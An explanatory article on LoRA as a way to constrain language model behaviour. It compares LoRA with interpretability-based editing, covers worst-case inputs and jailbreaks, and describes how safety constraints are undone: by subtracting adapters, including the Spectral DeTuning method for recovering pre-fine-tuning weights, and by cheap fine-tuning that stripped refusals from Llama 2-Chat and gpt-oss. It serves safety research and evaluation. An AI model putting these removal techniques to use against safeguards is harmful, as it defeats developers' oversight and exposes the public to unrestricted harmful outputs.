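# Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a baseline for constraining model behaviour: reversal, worst-case inputs and comparison with interpretability-based editing

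## What LoRA does and what it means to constrain a model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning a large language model that uses relatively few computing resources. It leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Researchers at Microsoft introduced it in 2021 to adapt one large model to many tasks, such as summarising text or writing database queries. Developers now also use it to impose constraints, which are changes meant to stop a model from showing some behaviour or using some knowledge. A constraint might make a model refuse requests for political propaganda, or lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject.

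*Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (Joseph, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong, compared LoRA with sparse feature circuits, a method that traces a behaviour to parts inside the model and then intervenes on those parts. Joseph wrote that LoRA constrains the model through its weights and sparse feature circuits through its activations, though the circuit approach was still "blue sky research". A commenter replied that the two are quite different. The commenter called LoRA practical, but said that people can reverse it very easily and that it performs poorly in the worst case. Sparse feature circuits, according to the commenter, are very resource-intensive, and on larger models they need far more parts or can cover only some of the layers, but "if it worked" the method would probably do far better in the worst case. The commenter concluded that LoRA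 is a good baseline for some of the same tasks, meaning a standard method that takes few resources and that a new method ought to beat.

The reply is a few sentences long and cites no evidence. The commenter states LoRA's weaknesses as fact, but the claimed strength of circuits is a prediction about a method that did not yet work at scale. Testing either claim requires defining "reversed" and "worst case" carefully and understanding what LoRA changes in a model.

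### Weights, activations and the low-rank update

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In between, a stack of layers processes the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which differ with every input. The weights are numbers that stay the same for every input, and most of them are in large matrices. A typical step in a layer multiplies a list of activations x by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, h = Wx. Simple nonlinear functions sit between many of these multiplications, and the model would be much less capable without them.

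Training sets the weights. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller and narrower set of examples, and full fine-tuning allows every weight to move. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, that means a change made up of 175 billion numbers and a complete new copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a task needs is much simpler than its size suggests. They froze W and wrote the new matrix as

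W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are thin matrices. A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is the rank, a small number that the developer picks before training. The constant α scales the addition. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. The developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or add it into W. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the original model.

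A computes r weighted sums of the entries in the incoming activations, and B turns those sums into a correction to the layer's output. Training changes the directions B uses but not their number, so the correction to that layer is always a mixture of at most r directions.

A matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs holds n_in × n_out numbers, while its rank-r adapter holds r(n_in + n_out) (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the adapter holds 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the matrix's 16,777,216. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the file that each new task requires from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

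This is most of what the commenter meant by "practical". The other part is that the savings usually come with little loss of quality. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for most of the training done after a model's initial training on text.

### A small update can still change a great deal

LoRA restricts the update to low rank, which does not mean that the tuned model has less room to misbehave. The layer still computes Wx in full and adds the correction to it. The altered activations then pass through all the later layers, where a small change can lead to a very different output.

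In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank LoRA well below its usual minimum size. They used reinforcement learning (training on a reward for correct answers) to train 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%. The 76% baseline is somewhat uncertain because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%. But in that table, accuracy on a much harder set of competition problems also rose from 3.3% to 16.0% with the same 13 numbers. Training so small an update on worked examples was less effective, reaching 83% on the word problems.

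Rank limits which models fine-tuning can reach. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that LoRA can turn a transformer, the standard design of language model, into any other of the same size if the rank is half the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). For a model with an embedding size of 4,096, that would be rank 2,048, but people who train constraints typically use ranks between 2 and 32. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a given low-rank adapter can produce a given target model, such as one that refuses in every case where it should. A low rank also doesn't make any response impossible, because a fine-tuned model still assigns some probability to every possible continuation. Any constraint that a LoRA adapter imposes comes from the loss that the developer trained it on.

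### How a developer trains a constraint

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For a constraint it commonly has two parts:

loss = − average over H of log p(y | x) + λ × average over G of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

H is a set of prompts x on which the developer wants a new response y, such as a refusal, and p is the probability the model gives that response. The first part shrinks as the wanted response becomes more likely. G is a set of ordinary prompts on which the model should behave as before. The second part compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities p with the original model's p₀ using the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the original model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the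 probabilities haven't changed. The number λ sets how strongly the second part penalises side effects.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a loss of this kind to train LoRA adapters on a deliberately trivial task, making a small model finish every emoticon as a surprised face without changing the surrounding text. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, had a more typical goal. They wanted the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to refuse to help with political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. They trained rank-32 adapters on refusals and, in some runs, added benign prompts under a KL penalty.

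The second part of the loss is there to limit refusals of harmless prompts. In their experiments, training on the harmful prompts alone raised refusals of political manipulation from 9.47% to 84.75% and cut the average rate of unsafe answers on three broader tests from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the trained model also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in the test set XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous, while the original model refused 2%. In separate runs that included benign prompts under the penalty, false refusals on XSTest were 15.2% when the sample answers came from an outside source and 5.2% when they came from the model itself. A refusal rate on harmful prompts therefore means little without one for harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

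Other work uses LoRA in much the same role. *SCALPEL* (2026) applies rank-2 adapters to remove a chosen capability from a model. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), an interpretability-based method, edits only the weights in a circuit tied to refusal. One of its baselines is a LoRA adapter trained on about 700 refusals for each model and type of harm, which is the kind of comparison the commenter suggested.

### Two ways to undo a constraint

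"Reversed" can mean two things. One is reversal by subtraction, which removes the adapter or recovers the earlier weights. Hu and colleagues described this in 2021 as a convenience, because an operator who has added BA into W can subtract it and add the adapter for another task with very little memory overhead. This kind of reversal needs no training or data, but it does require either the adapter or a copy of the original weights, which can be downloaded if the base model is public.

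An attacker can reverse a constraint by training the model further, usually on little data, without first removing the constraint. The attacker needs access to the weights, or to a service that fine-tunes the model on a customer's examples, but does not need the original model. The best-known early case is *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), in which the retrained model refused 5 of 520 harmful requests. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), nearly all attacks on safety-trained Llama and Qwen models succeeded after training on data containing 5% harmful question-and-answer pairs.

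In both of those cases, LoRA removed the constraint. Meta had not used LoRA to train the refusals into Llama 2-Chat, so the result shows that Meta's safety training was fragile and that LoRA can break it cheaply. It does not show whether a constraint imposed with LoRA is more fragile than one imposed by full fine-tuning. People easily confuse these two issues when they call LoRA "easy to reverse".

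### Average case and worst case

Someone who can only type prompts into a chat window can do neither kind of reversal. Their remaining option is to look for an input on which the constraint fails, which is why worst-case performance matters.

Suppose a constraint should hold on 1,000 prompts but fails on one of them. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a success as 0, the average loss is only 0.001, but the maximum loss is 1, the same as for a model with no constraint. A tester who draws 100 of the prompts at random has a nine in ten chance of missing the failure, while an attacker who knows the failing prompt will succeed every time.

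Written out, average-case performance is the expected loss E[L(θ, x)] over inputs x from some distribution, with θ standing for the model's weights. Worst-case performance is the maximum of L(θ, x) over a set S of allowed inputs. The standard treatment is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers and combined the two. For each image they took the worst loss over all small alterations δ in a permitted set S, and then trained the network to make the average of those worst losses small:

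minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum loss in this formula depends on the choice of S. In the toy case, removing the one bad prompt from the allowed set would reduce the maximum loss to 0 without changing the model. For images, S can be defined by a limit on how much each pixel may change, but language models have no equally natural choice. S could be every prompt up to a certain length, or a fixed list of requests with any string of characters attached, and a constraint that holds for one choice may fail for another. The commenter's claim about worst-case performance is hard to check because it doesn't specify S.

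A second difficulty is that nobody can try every prompt. Researchers search for bad inputs and report the worst one they find, so the true maximum may be higher. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, illustrate how much ordinary testing can miss. They picked outputs that small transformers produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and needed about 4.3 billion samples per model and input distribution to establish the true rates. A tester with 65,536 samples, the number they allowed their estimation methods, would almost always see none of these outputs.

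Rare failures can matter even without an attacker. If a model fails on one in 1,000 prompts, it has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once on 5,000 random prompts. Parulekar and Liu (2026) make the same general point about large-scale use in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. An attacker makes the problem much worse by choosing the distribution of prompts. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that break the model and add them to the training data. However, Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others.

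If LoRA does poorly in the worst case, the cause may be the usual loss more than the low rank. The two-part loss for a constraint is an average over prompts, and a model trained on an average can keep rare failures whether the developer changed 0.39% of its parameters or all of them. A developer can also train an adapter on a worst-case loss. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) does this, using LoRA adapters on all layers for adversarial training against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Low rank could still matter, because Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. A very small update could therefore reach its capacity limit sooner in worst-case training. But that result concerns the size of whole image classifiers, so it is only a hint about the rank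 of an update to a language model.

### Editing a model by way of its internal parts

The commenter's alternative starts from the activations, and the usual tool for interpreting them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a model's activations while the model stays frozen. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), an SAE turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z = f(W_e h + b_e), then rebuilds the original as ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d), where f and g are simple functions and the W's and b's are the SAE's weights. Researchers train the SAE so that ĥ closely matches h and nearly all the entries of z are zero. Each set of activations is therefore represented as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

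The items in that dictionary are features, each corresponding to a direction in the model's activations and, researchers hope, to one recognisable concept. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, counts a feature as interpretable when its values track whether a single concept is present. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. A good label does not prove that the model uses the feature. Joseph raised this worry about a pie feature in an image model, which might have had no influence on whether the model recognised a pie. Researchers can test for influence by switching the feature off and seeing whether the output changes.

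Interpretability-based editing first identifies the parts of a model that produce a behaviour and then alters them, either in the activations while the model runs or permanently in the weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) listed targeted model editing among the things SAEs might make possible. Bushnaq and colleagues edited weights in their recent emoticon experiment. They split the model's matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another, found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, and replaced its write direction by hand. The resulting change to the matrix has rank one, so it has the same form as the smallest LoRA update, and anyone with the original weights could subtract it just as easily. But gradient descent finds a LoRA update that works on the training prompts, by whatever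 route, whereas the hand edit targets a mechanism. If every input that triggers a behaviour does so through that mechanism, disabling it should also prevent the behaviour on inputs that nobody thought to test. This is the reason to expect better worst-case performance from such edits. It depends on the researcher having found the whole mechanism, and Joseph acknowledged that a model's representations may be too distributed for neurons or SAE features to capture it.

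## What a low-rank update leaves in the weights, and how it can be subtracted

LoRA confines the change in each matrix to a few directions, which might by itself make a constraint on the model's behaviour weak. If so, adapters should learn less than full fine-tuning does from the same data. Most comparisons that test this use ordinary tasks such as mathematics or following instructions, and only a few involve safety.

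### How much a small adapter can learn

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. The main experiments used an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset. The researchers repeated each run at several learning rates (the size of each training step) so that a badly chosen rate would not decide the result. They measured log loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct text a lower probability. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved along nearly the same curve. Low-rank adapters followed that curve for a while, then fell behind roughly when they ran out of capacity.

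The match depends on the training settings and on which matrices LoRA adapts. LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, and it sometimes did worse when each training step averaged over many examples. Adapters on only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, did worse than adapters on the larger matrices that process each token separately, even with about the same number of trained parameters (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion).

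A constraint is unlikely to use up an adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and say training text contains roughly 1 bit of information per token. At those rates, 1,000 refusals of 100 tokens each contain about 100,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters and can store about 6 million bits. Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity per example, because each attempt yields only about one bit, indicating whether the answer was right. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, yielding about 320,000 bits, and rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. Adversarial training could require much more capacity.

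Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, review several other comparisons that were less favourable to LoRA. Across more than 100 tasks on one small model, LoRA scored 1.96 points lower on average. On Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. But they note that in many such comparisons, one method was tuned more carefully than the other, or the results came from a single run.

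Their own experiment controls for this. They trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples, rank-16 adapters and up to 15 random seeds per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. For one of the two model designs, they also used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method, and the gap closed.

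Both methods did badly on unfamiliar prompts. On adversarial jailbreaks, the trained models scored 8 to 23 points below an 8-billion-parameter model given only instructions. They also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%. The trained models were classifiers, not models trained to refuse, and the larger model had the advantage of size. Still, the small models also did badly with full fine-tuning, which suggests that the low rank was not their main problem.

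### New directions in the weights

Two models can perform equally well with quite different weights. To compare them, researchers use singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a number σ, called the singular value, and outputs the result along a direction u. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has two pieces, with singular values 3 and 1. Sorting the pieces from largest to smallest σ puts the matrix's strongest effects first. A matrix of rank r has exactly r pieces with a nonzero σ.

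In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared weight matrices before and after training using SVD, which splits a matrix into components that each have a direction and a strength. They studied Llama models trained on code, mathematics or instructions, and RoBERTa, a smaller model, trained on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing components. LoRA often added what they call an intruder dimension, a strong new component whose direction resembled none of the old ones.

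The formal test uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A singular vector of the tuned matrix is an intruder if its similarity to every singular vector of the original falls below a chosen threshold. Intruders can exist even though the original vectors span the whole space, because in 4,096 dimensions a vector spread evenly over all of them has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, to each.

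Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among the ten strongest pieces of each matrix, but LoRA models did at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to 256 in Llama 2. A Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. With a different choice of the scaling constant α, even very large ranks produced intruders, so rank was not the only cause. Shuttleworth and colleagues explain the effect with the simple case of adding a random direction to a matrix. The direction is almost certainly nearly at right angles to all the existing ones, so it becomes an intruder if its strength exceeds the matrix's largest singular value.

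*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) examines how strong an update must be for this to happen. Layers above this threshold, according to the paper's theory, accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting the strength of the LoRA update layer by layer cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model without reducing task performance.

Forgetting here means getting worse at predicting the kind of text the model originally learned from, or at unrelated tasks. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy, but it forgot more at high learning rates. The number of intruders rose with forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in RoBERTa and 0.59 in Llama 2.

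To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix and changed nothing else. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa, weakening a neighbouring original piece instead made forgetting worse.

Someone trying to remove a constraint might use the same operation, since intruder dimensions look like traces of the adapter. These results suggest that it would often work poorly, because the trained skill mostly survived. Less of the skill survived at low ranks. The same cut at rank 16 lowered accuracy on mathematics by 15%, and a cut to 10% in a rank-1 RoBERTa model lowered accuracy on one task by 18.7%. Shuttleworth and colleagues did not test refusals, which may be stored differently.

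In their last experiment, they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, as a developer might when adding constraints one at a time. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. The LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did, and the lowest-rank models lost the most. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this build-up, but it also makes each of them easier to remove.

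### When an adapter acts like a fixed push

At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds (α/r)(a·x)b to the layer's output. The input x affects only the size and sign of this addition, which is always along b. If a·x is 0.97 for one prompt and 1.03 for another, the adapter adds almost the same vector to both. Activation steering deliberately adds a fixed steering vector to a model's activations to push it towards some concept. An adapter can easily learn to imitate this, because activations in language models often have a few very large components that barely change between inputs, and the row a can align with one of them.

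Adapters of higher rank can also end up using a single direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. One task taught the model always to choose the safe option in invented scenarios, or always the risky one. The researchers recorded what an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In nearly all of the 780 possible pairs, the two additions lay along the same line, so the adapter in effect used one direction although its rank allowed 64.

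Wang and colleagues then discarded the adapter and trained a single steering vector from scratch. It generalised at least as well as the adapter on every task except one with a hidden trigger. The vectors were also partly interpretable. The words most closely aligned with the vector extracted from the "safe" adapter included "cautious" and terms for lowering or reducing in several languages. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) used a similar extraction and also found that one vector could recover a behaviour taught by LoRA.

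If a LoRA constraint works this way, it pushes every prompt in about the same direction by about the same amount, and a prompt that pulls hard enough the other way might overcome it. Low-rank constraints would then have a specific weakness to worst-case inputs, but Wang and colleagues did not test their adapters against attacks. Their hidden-trigger task also shows that a constant push can have effects that depend on the prompt. The model had to choose risky options only if the trigger was present. One vector, added at the last token every time, achieved almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, because later layers responded to it differently when the trigger was there.

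### Reading what a narrow fine-tune taught

Fine-tuning that shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction leaves a trace that other people can find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They took the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer and averaged it at each of the first five tokens. These averages indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the averages translated into words such as "culinary", and adding them to the model's activations made it write recipes in reply to unrelated prompts.

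The researchers tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They gave the differences to an AI agent and let it ask each model five questions. The agent identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases with 50 questions. Finer details were harder to identify. The agent with the differences got most of them right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

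Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to narrow training data. If every example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the training. In one of the three models tested, the ordinary text also weakened the false facts that the training was meant to teach. The kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A constraint trained only on refusals of one type of request would probably be easy to read, but the benign prompts that developers add to limit false refusals may also help hide it.

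Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They created 4,760 rank-one updates, each making the model bring up a particular topic when a prompt began with a secret code. They trained the describing adapter on all but 100 of these updates, then tested whether it enabled the model to name the topics of the remaining 100. An AI judge gave the answers an average of 4.76 out of 5. Guesses based on the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

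The same adapter worked well on full fine-tuning of Gemma3-4B and less well on Qwen3-4B, so the readable information is not specific to low-rank updates. But an adapter trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa.

Both methods require the original model, either to compute the differences or to train the describing adapter. Someone who has the original model can avoid a constraint by running that model instead, so these traces are mainly useful to auditors who want to know what a fine-tuned model has learned.

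### Subtracting the adapter

If the adapter is a separate file, a user can run the base model without it. Thinking Machines point out that one server can keep a single base model in memory with many adapters and apply a different one to each request.

A merged adapter is harder to subtract than one stored separately, because the file contains only the sum of the original weights and the update. If the base model is not public, someone with only one merged model cannot recover the original weights, since many combinations of weights and update give the same sum. Someone with several models tuned from the same base can recover them.

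Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how to subtract low-rank updates by comparing several models fine-tuned from the same weights. Suppose three developers start from the same 3 by 3 matrix, and each adds 3 to one entry, in a different row. Each change has rank one, and the attacker sees only the three changed copies.

| | Original (hidden) | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
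|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 1, 0 | **7**, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 5, 1 | 2, **8**, 1 | 2, 5, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 3, **9** |

A majority vote is enough here because each row is the same in two of the three copies. With only two copies, say 1 and 2, we could not tell whether the first row was originally 4, 1, 0 or 7, 1, 0. A matrix that takes its first row from copy 1 and its second from copy 2 also differs from each copy by a rank-one change, so it fits the two copies as well as the original does.

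Real adapters change nearly every entry, which rules out voting. Horwitz and colleagues rely on low rank instead. They look for one shared matrix W and a separate change Mᵢ for each copy W'ᵢ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

minimise Σ ‖W'ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank at most r

Their method, Spectral DeTuning, starts with the average of the copies as its estimate of W. It subtracts this estimate from each copy, applies SVD to the remainder, and keeps the r largest components as the estimated change for that copy. It then subtracts each estimated change from the corresponding copy, averages the results to get a better estimate of W, and repeats.

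In the example, the average is wrong by 1 in each of the three changed positions. Copy 1 differs from the average by 2 in its own changed position and by −1 in the other two. Removing the strongest piece, the 2, from copy 1 leaves an error of 1 in that position. The same happens with the other copies, so the new average is wrong by 1/3 in each position. The next round reduces the error to 1/9, and after ten rounds it is below 0.00002.

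Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned Mistral in two stages, first on example conversations and then on preferences between answers, a common way to align a model. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error in the weights, averaged over layers, so lower is better.

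| Model | Copies | Rank | One tuned copy | Average of copies | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 5 | 16 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, conversations | 12 | 64 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preferences | 8 | 64 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

For the preference-tuned Mistral, the typical error per weight fell from about one part in 100,000 to about one part in 100 billion. The recovered model gave answers very similar to those of the original, so the attack had in effect removed the alignment training. The attack needs no training data, never runs the model, and took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

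The attacker does not need to know the rank. The difference between two copies has a rank no greater than the sum of their adapters' ranks. The researchers combined these limits across all pairs and identified the correct ranks in every one of hundreds of tests. A copy made from a different base model can also be identified, because its difference from the others has full rank.

The method needs more tuned copies at higher ranks. With the number of copies fixed, the result for the image classifier worsened from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, which is hardly better than using a tuned copy as it is. LoRA is easier to reverse than full fine-tuning in this respect, because the method only works when each copy's change is low-rank, and full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the change in that way.

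The attack is also limited because the formula recovers whatever the copies have in common. If a developer merges one safety adapter into a model before release and customers then tune that model in different ways, every copy contains the safety adapter, so the attack would return the constrained model. The attack could recover the original only if the developer released several versions, each with its own alignment adapter. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no such family of models in 2024. They produced the Mistral copies themselves by training on different random subsets of the same data, and could check the result because Mistral's base weights are public. The Stable Diffusion copies came from a public website, but their adapters added visual styles rather than constraints.

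They knew of no defence for models already released. An attacker with only one merged copy and no base model will probably have to retrain that copy instead of subtracting the update.

### When reversibility is an advantage

Being able to undo a change to a model is useful because a constraint may make the model refuse too much, or an edited fact may turn out to be wrong. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, include reversibility among eight criteria for judging ways to adapt a model. They consider reversibility particularly important in safety-critical settings, where an operator may need to switch a change on or off quickly. They rate LoRA as reversible and full fine-tuning as not.

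*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes SoLA, an editing system built around this property. Each edit has its own adapter, frozen after training, and one or more keys, which are lists of activations from the last token of the edit's training inputs. For each new input, the system finds the nearest key. If the distance is below a threshold, the system switches on the matching adapter, and otherwise the original model answers. Deleting an edit's keys undoes that edit and leaves the others in place.

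In one example, the original model wrongly placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra. The edit changed its answer to Cancer, and deleting the key restored the wrong answer. Luo and colleagues show four such reversals and one edit that they kept, which still worked. Five examples are a small test, but the design all but guarantees this result because the base weights never change. Keeping the edits separate did not reduce quality either. On a task of reclassifying US Supreme Court documents, SoLA reached 97% accuracy on edited cases and 95% on the rest, slightly better than the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

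This arrangement suits corrections better than constraints. The unedited model handles any input too far from every key, so a user could escape a refusal stored this way by rewording the request enough. An operator who hosts the model can at least prevent users from deleting keys or unloading adapters, but anyone can do both once the weights are public.

Many interpretability-based edits can also be undone. Ostermann and colleagues also rate steering as reversible, because it changes activations only while the model runs. Anyone running their own copy of the model can leave out the steering step as easily as they can leave out an adapter.

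## Safety training undone by cheap fine-tuning: Llama 2-Chat and later models

Retraining a model to undo a constraint requires only the constrained model, whereas subtracting an update requires the adapter, the base model or several related copies. In 2023 Meta released the Llama 2-Chat models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had put a lot of effort into making them refuse harmful requests, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, published the same year, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the refusals with LoRA, using one graphics processor and less than $200 per model.

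### The Llama 2-Chat experiment

The largest retrained model refused 5 of 520 requests from AdvBench, a public test set. Lermen and colleagues thought AdvBench was too repetitive, since 24 of its requests are slight variations on how to build a bomb. It also leaves out large-scale risks such as biological weapons, so they built their own test, RefusalBench, with 783 requests in seven categories. They also checked the model's general ability on two standard tests.

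| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on RefusalBench | 78.9% | 0.4% |
| MMLU (school and professional knowledge) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag (common-sense completion of short texts) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

A program counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". This can miss refusals that are phrased unusually, so a person also read all 783 of the retrained model's answers and found only one more refusal. The refusal rate does not measure how useful the harmful answers were.

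In 2023, attackers could already avoid Meta's safety training by using models that other people had built from Meta's published base model. Those people had trained the models to follow instructions without showing them any refusals. According to Lermen and colleagues, these models refused slightly more often than the ones they had altered with LoRA, but still answered most harmful requests. With LoRA, an attacker could remove the refusals and keep everything else the model had learned from Meta's chat training. The researchers did not release the altered models, their training data or the exact method.

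Because Meta did not use LoRA to impose these refusals, the experiment does not show whether a constraint imposed with LoRA is more fragile than one imposed with full fine-tuning. To find out, someone would have to train two copies of a model on the same refusals, one with each method, and then attack both in the same way.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, its researchers assumed that somebody would remove the refusals and tried removing them from the larger model themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that some further reinforcement learning brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% and that the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks.

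They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. On four biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

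OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models.

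OpenAI judged the release acceptable because of what the model could not do even after hostile training, not because of its refusals. That conclusion applies to one model from 2025, and a developer would have to repeat the tests for each more capable one. Limiting what a model knows may also be difficult. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in the training text by about half, but gpt-oss did no worse on biology than a model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way.

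### Tests on 21 open-weight models

Lermen and colleagues tested one family of models, and OpenAI tested one model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, KDD data-mining conference, August 2026) covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used nine kinds of attack, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They scored answers from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was, rather than counting refusals.

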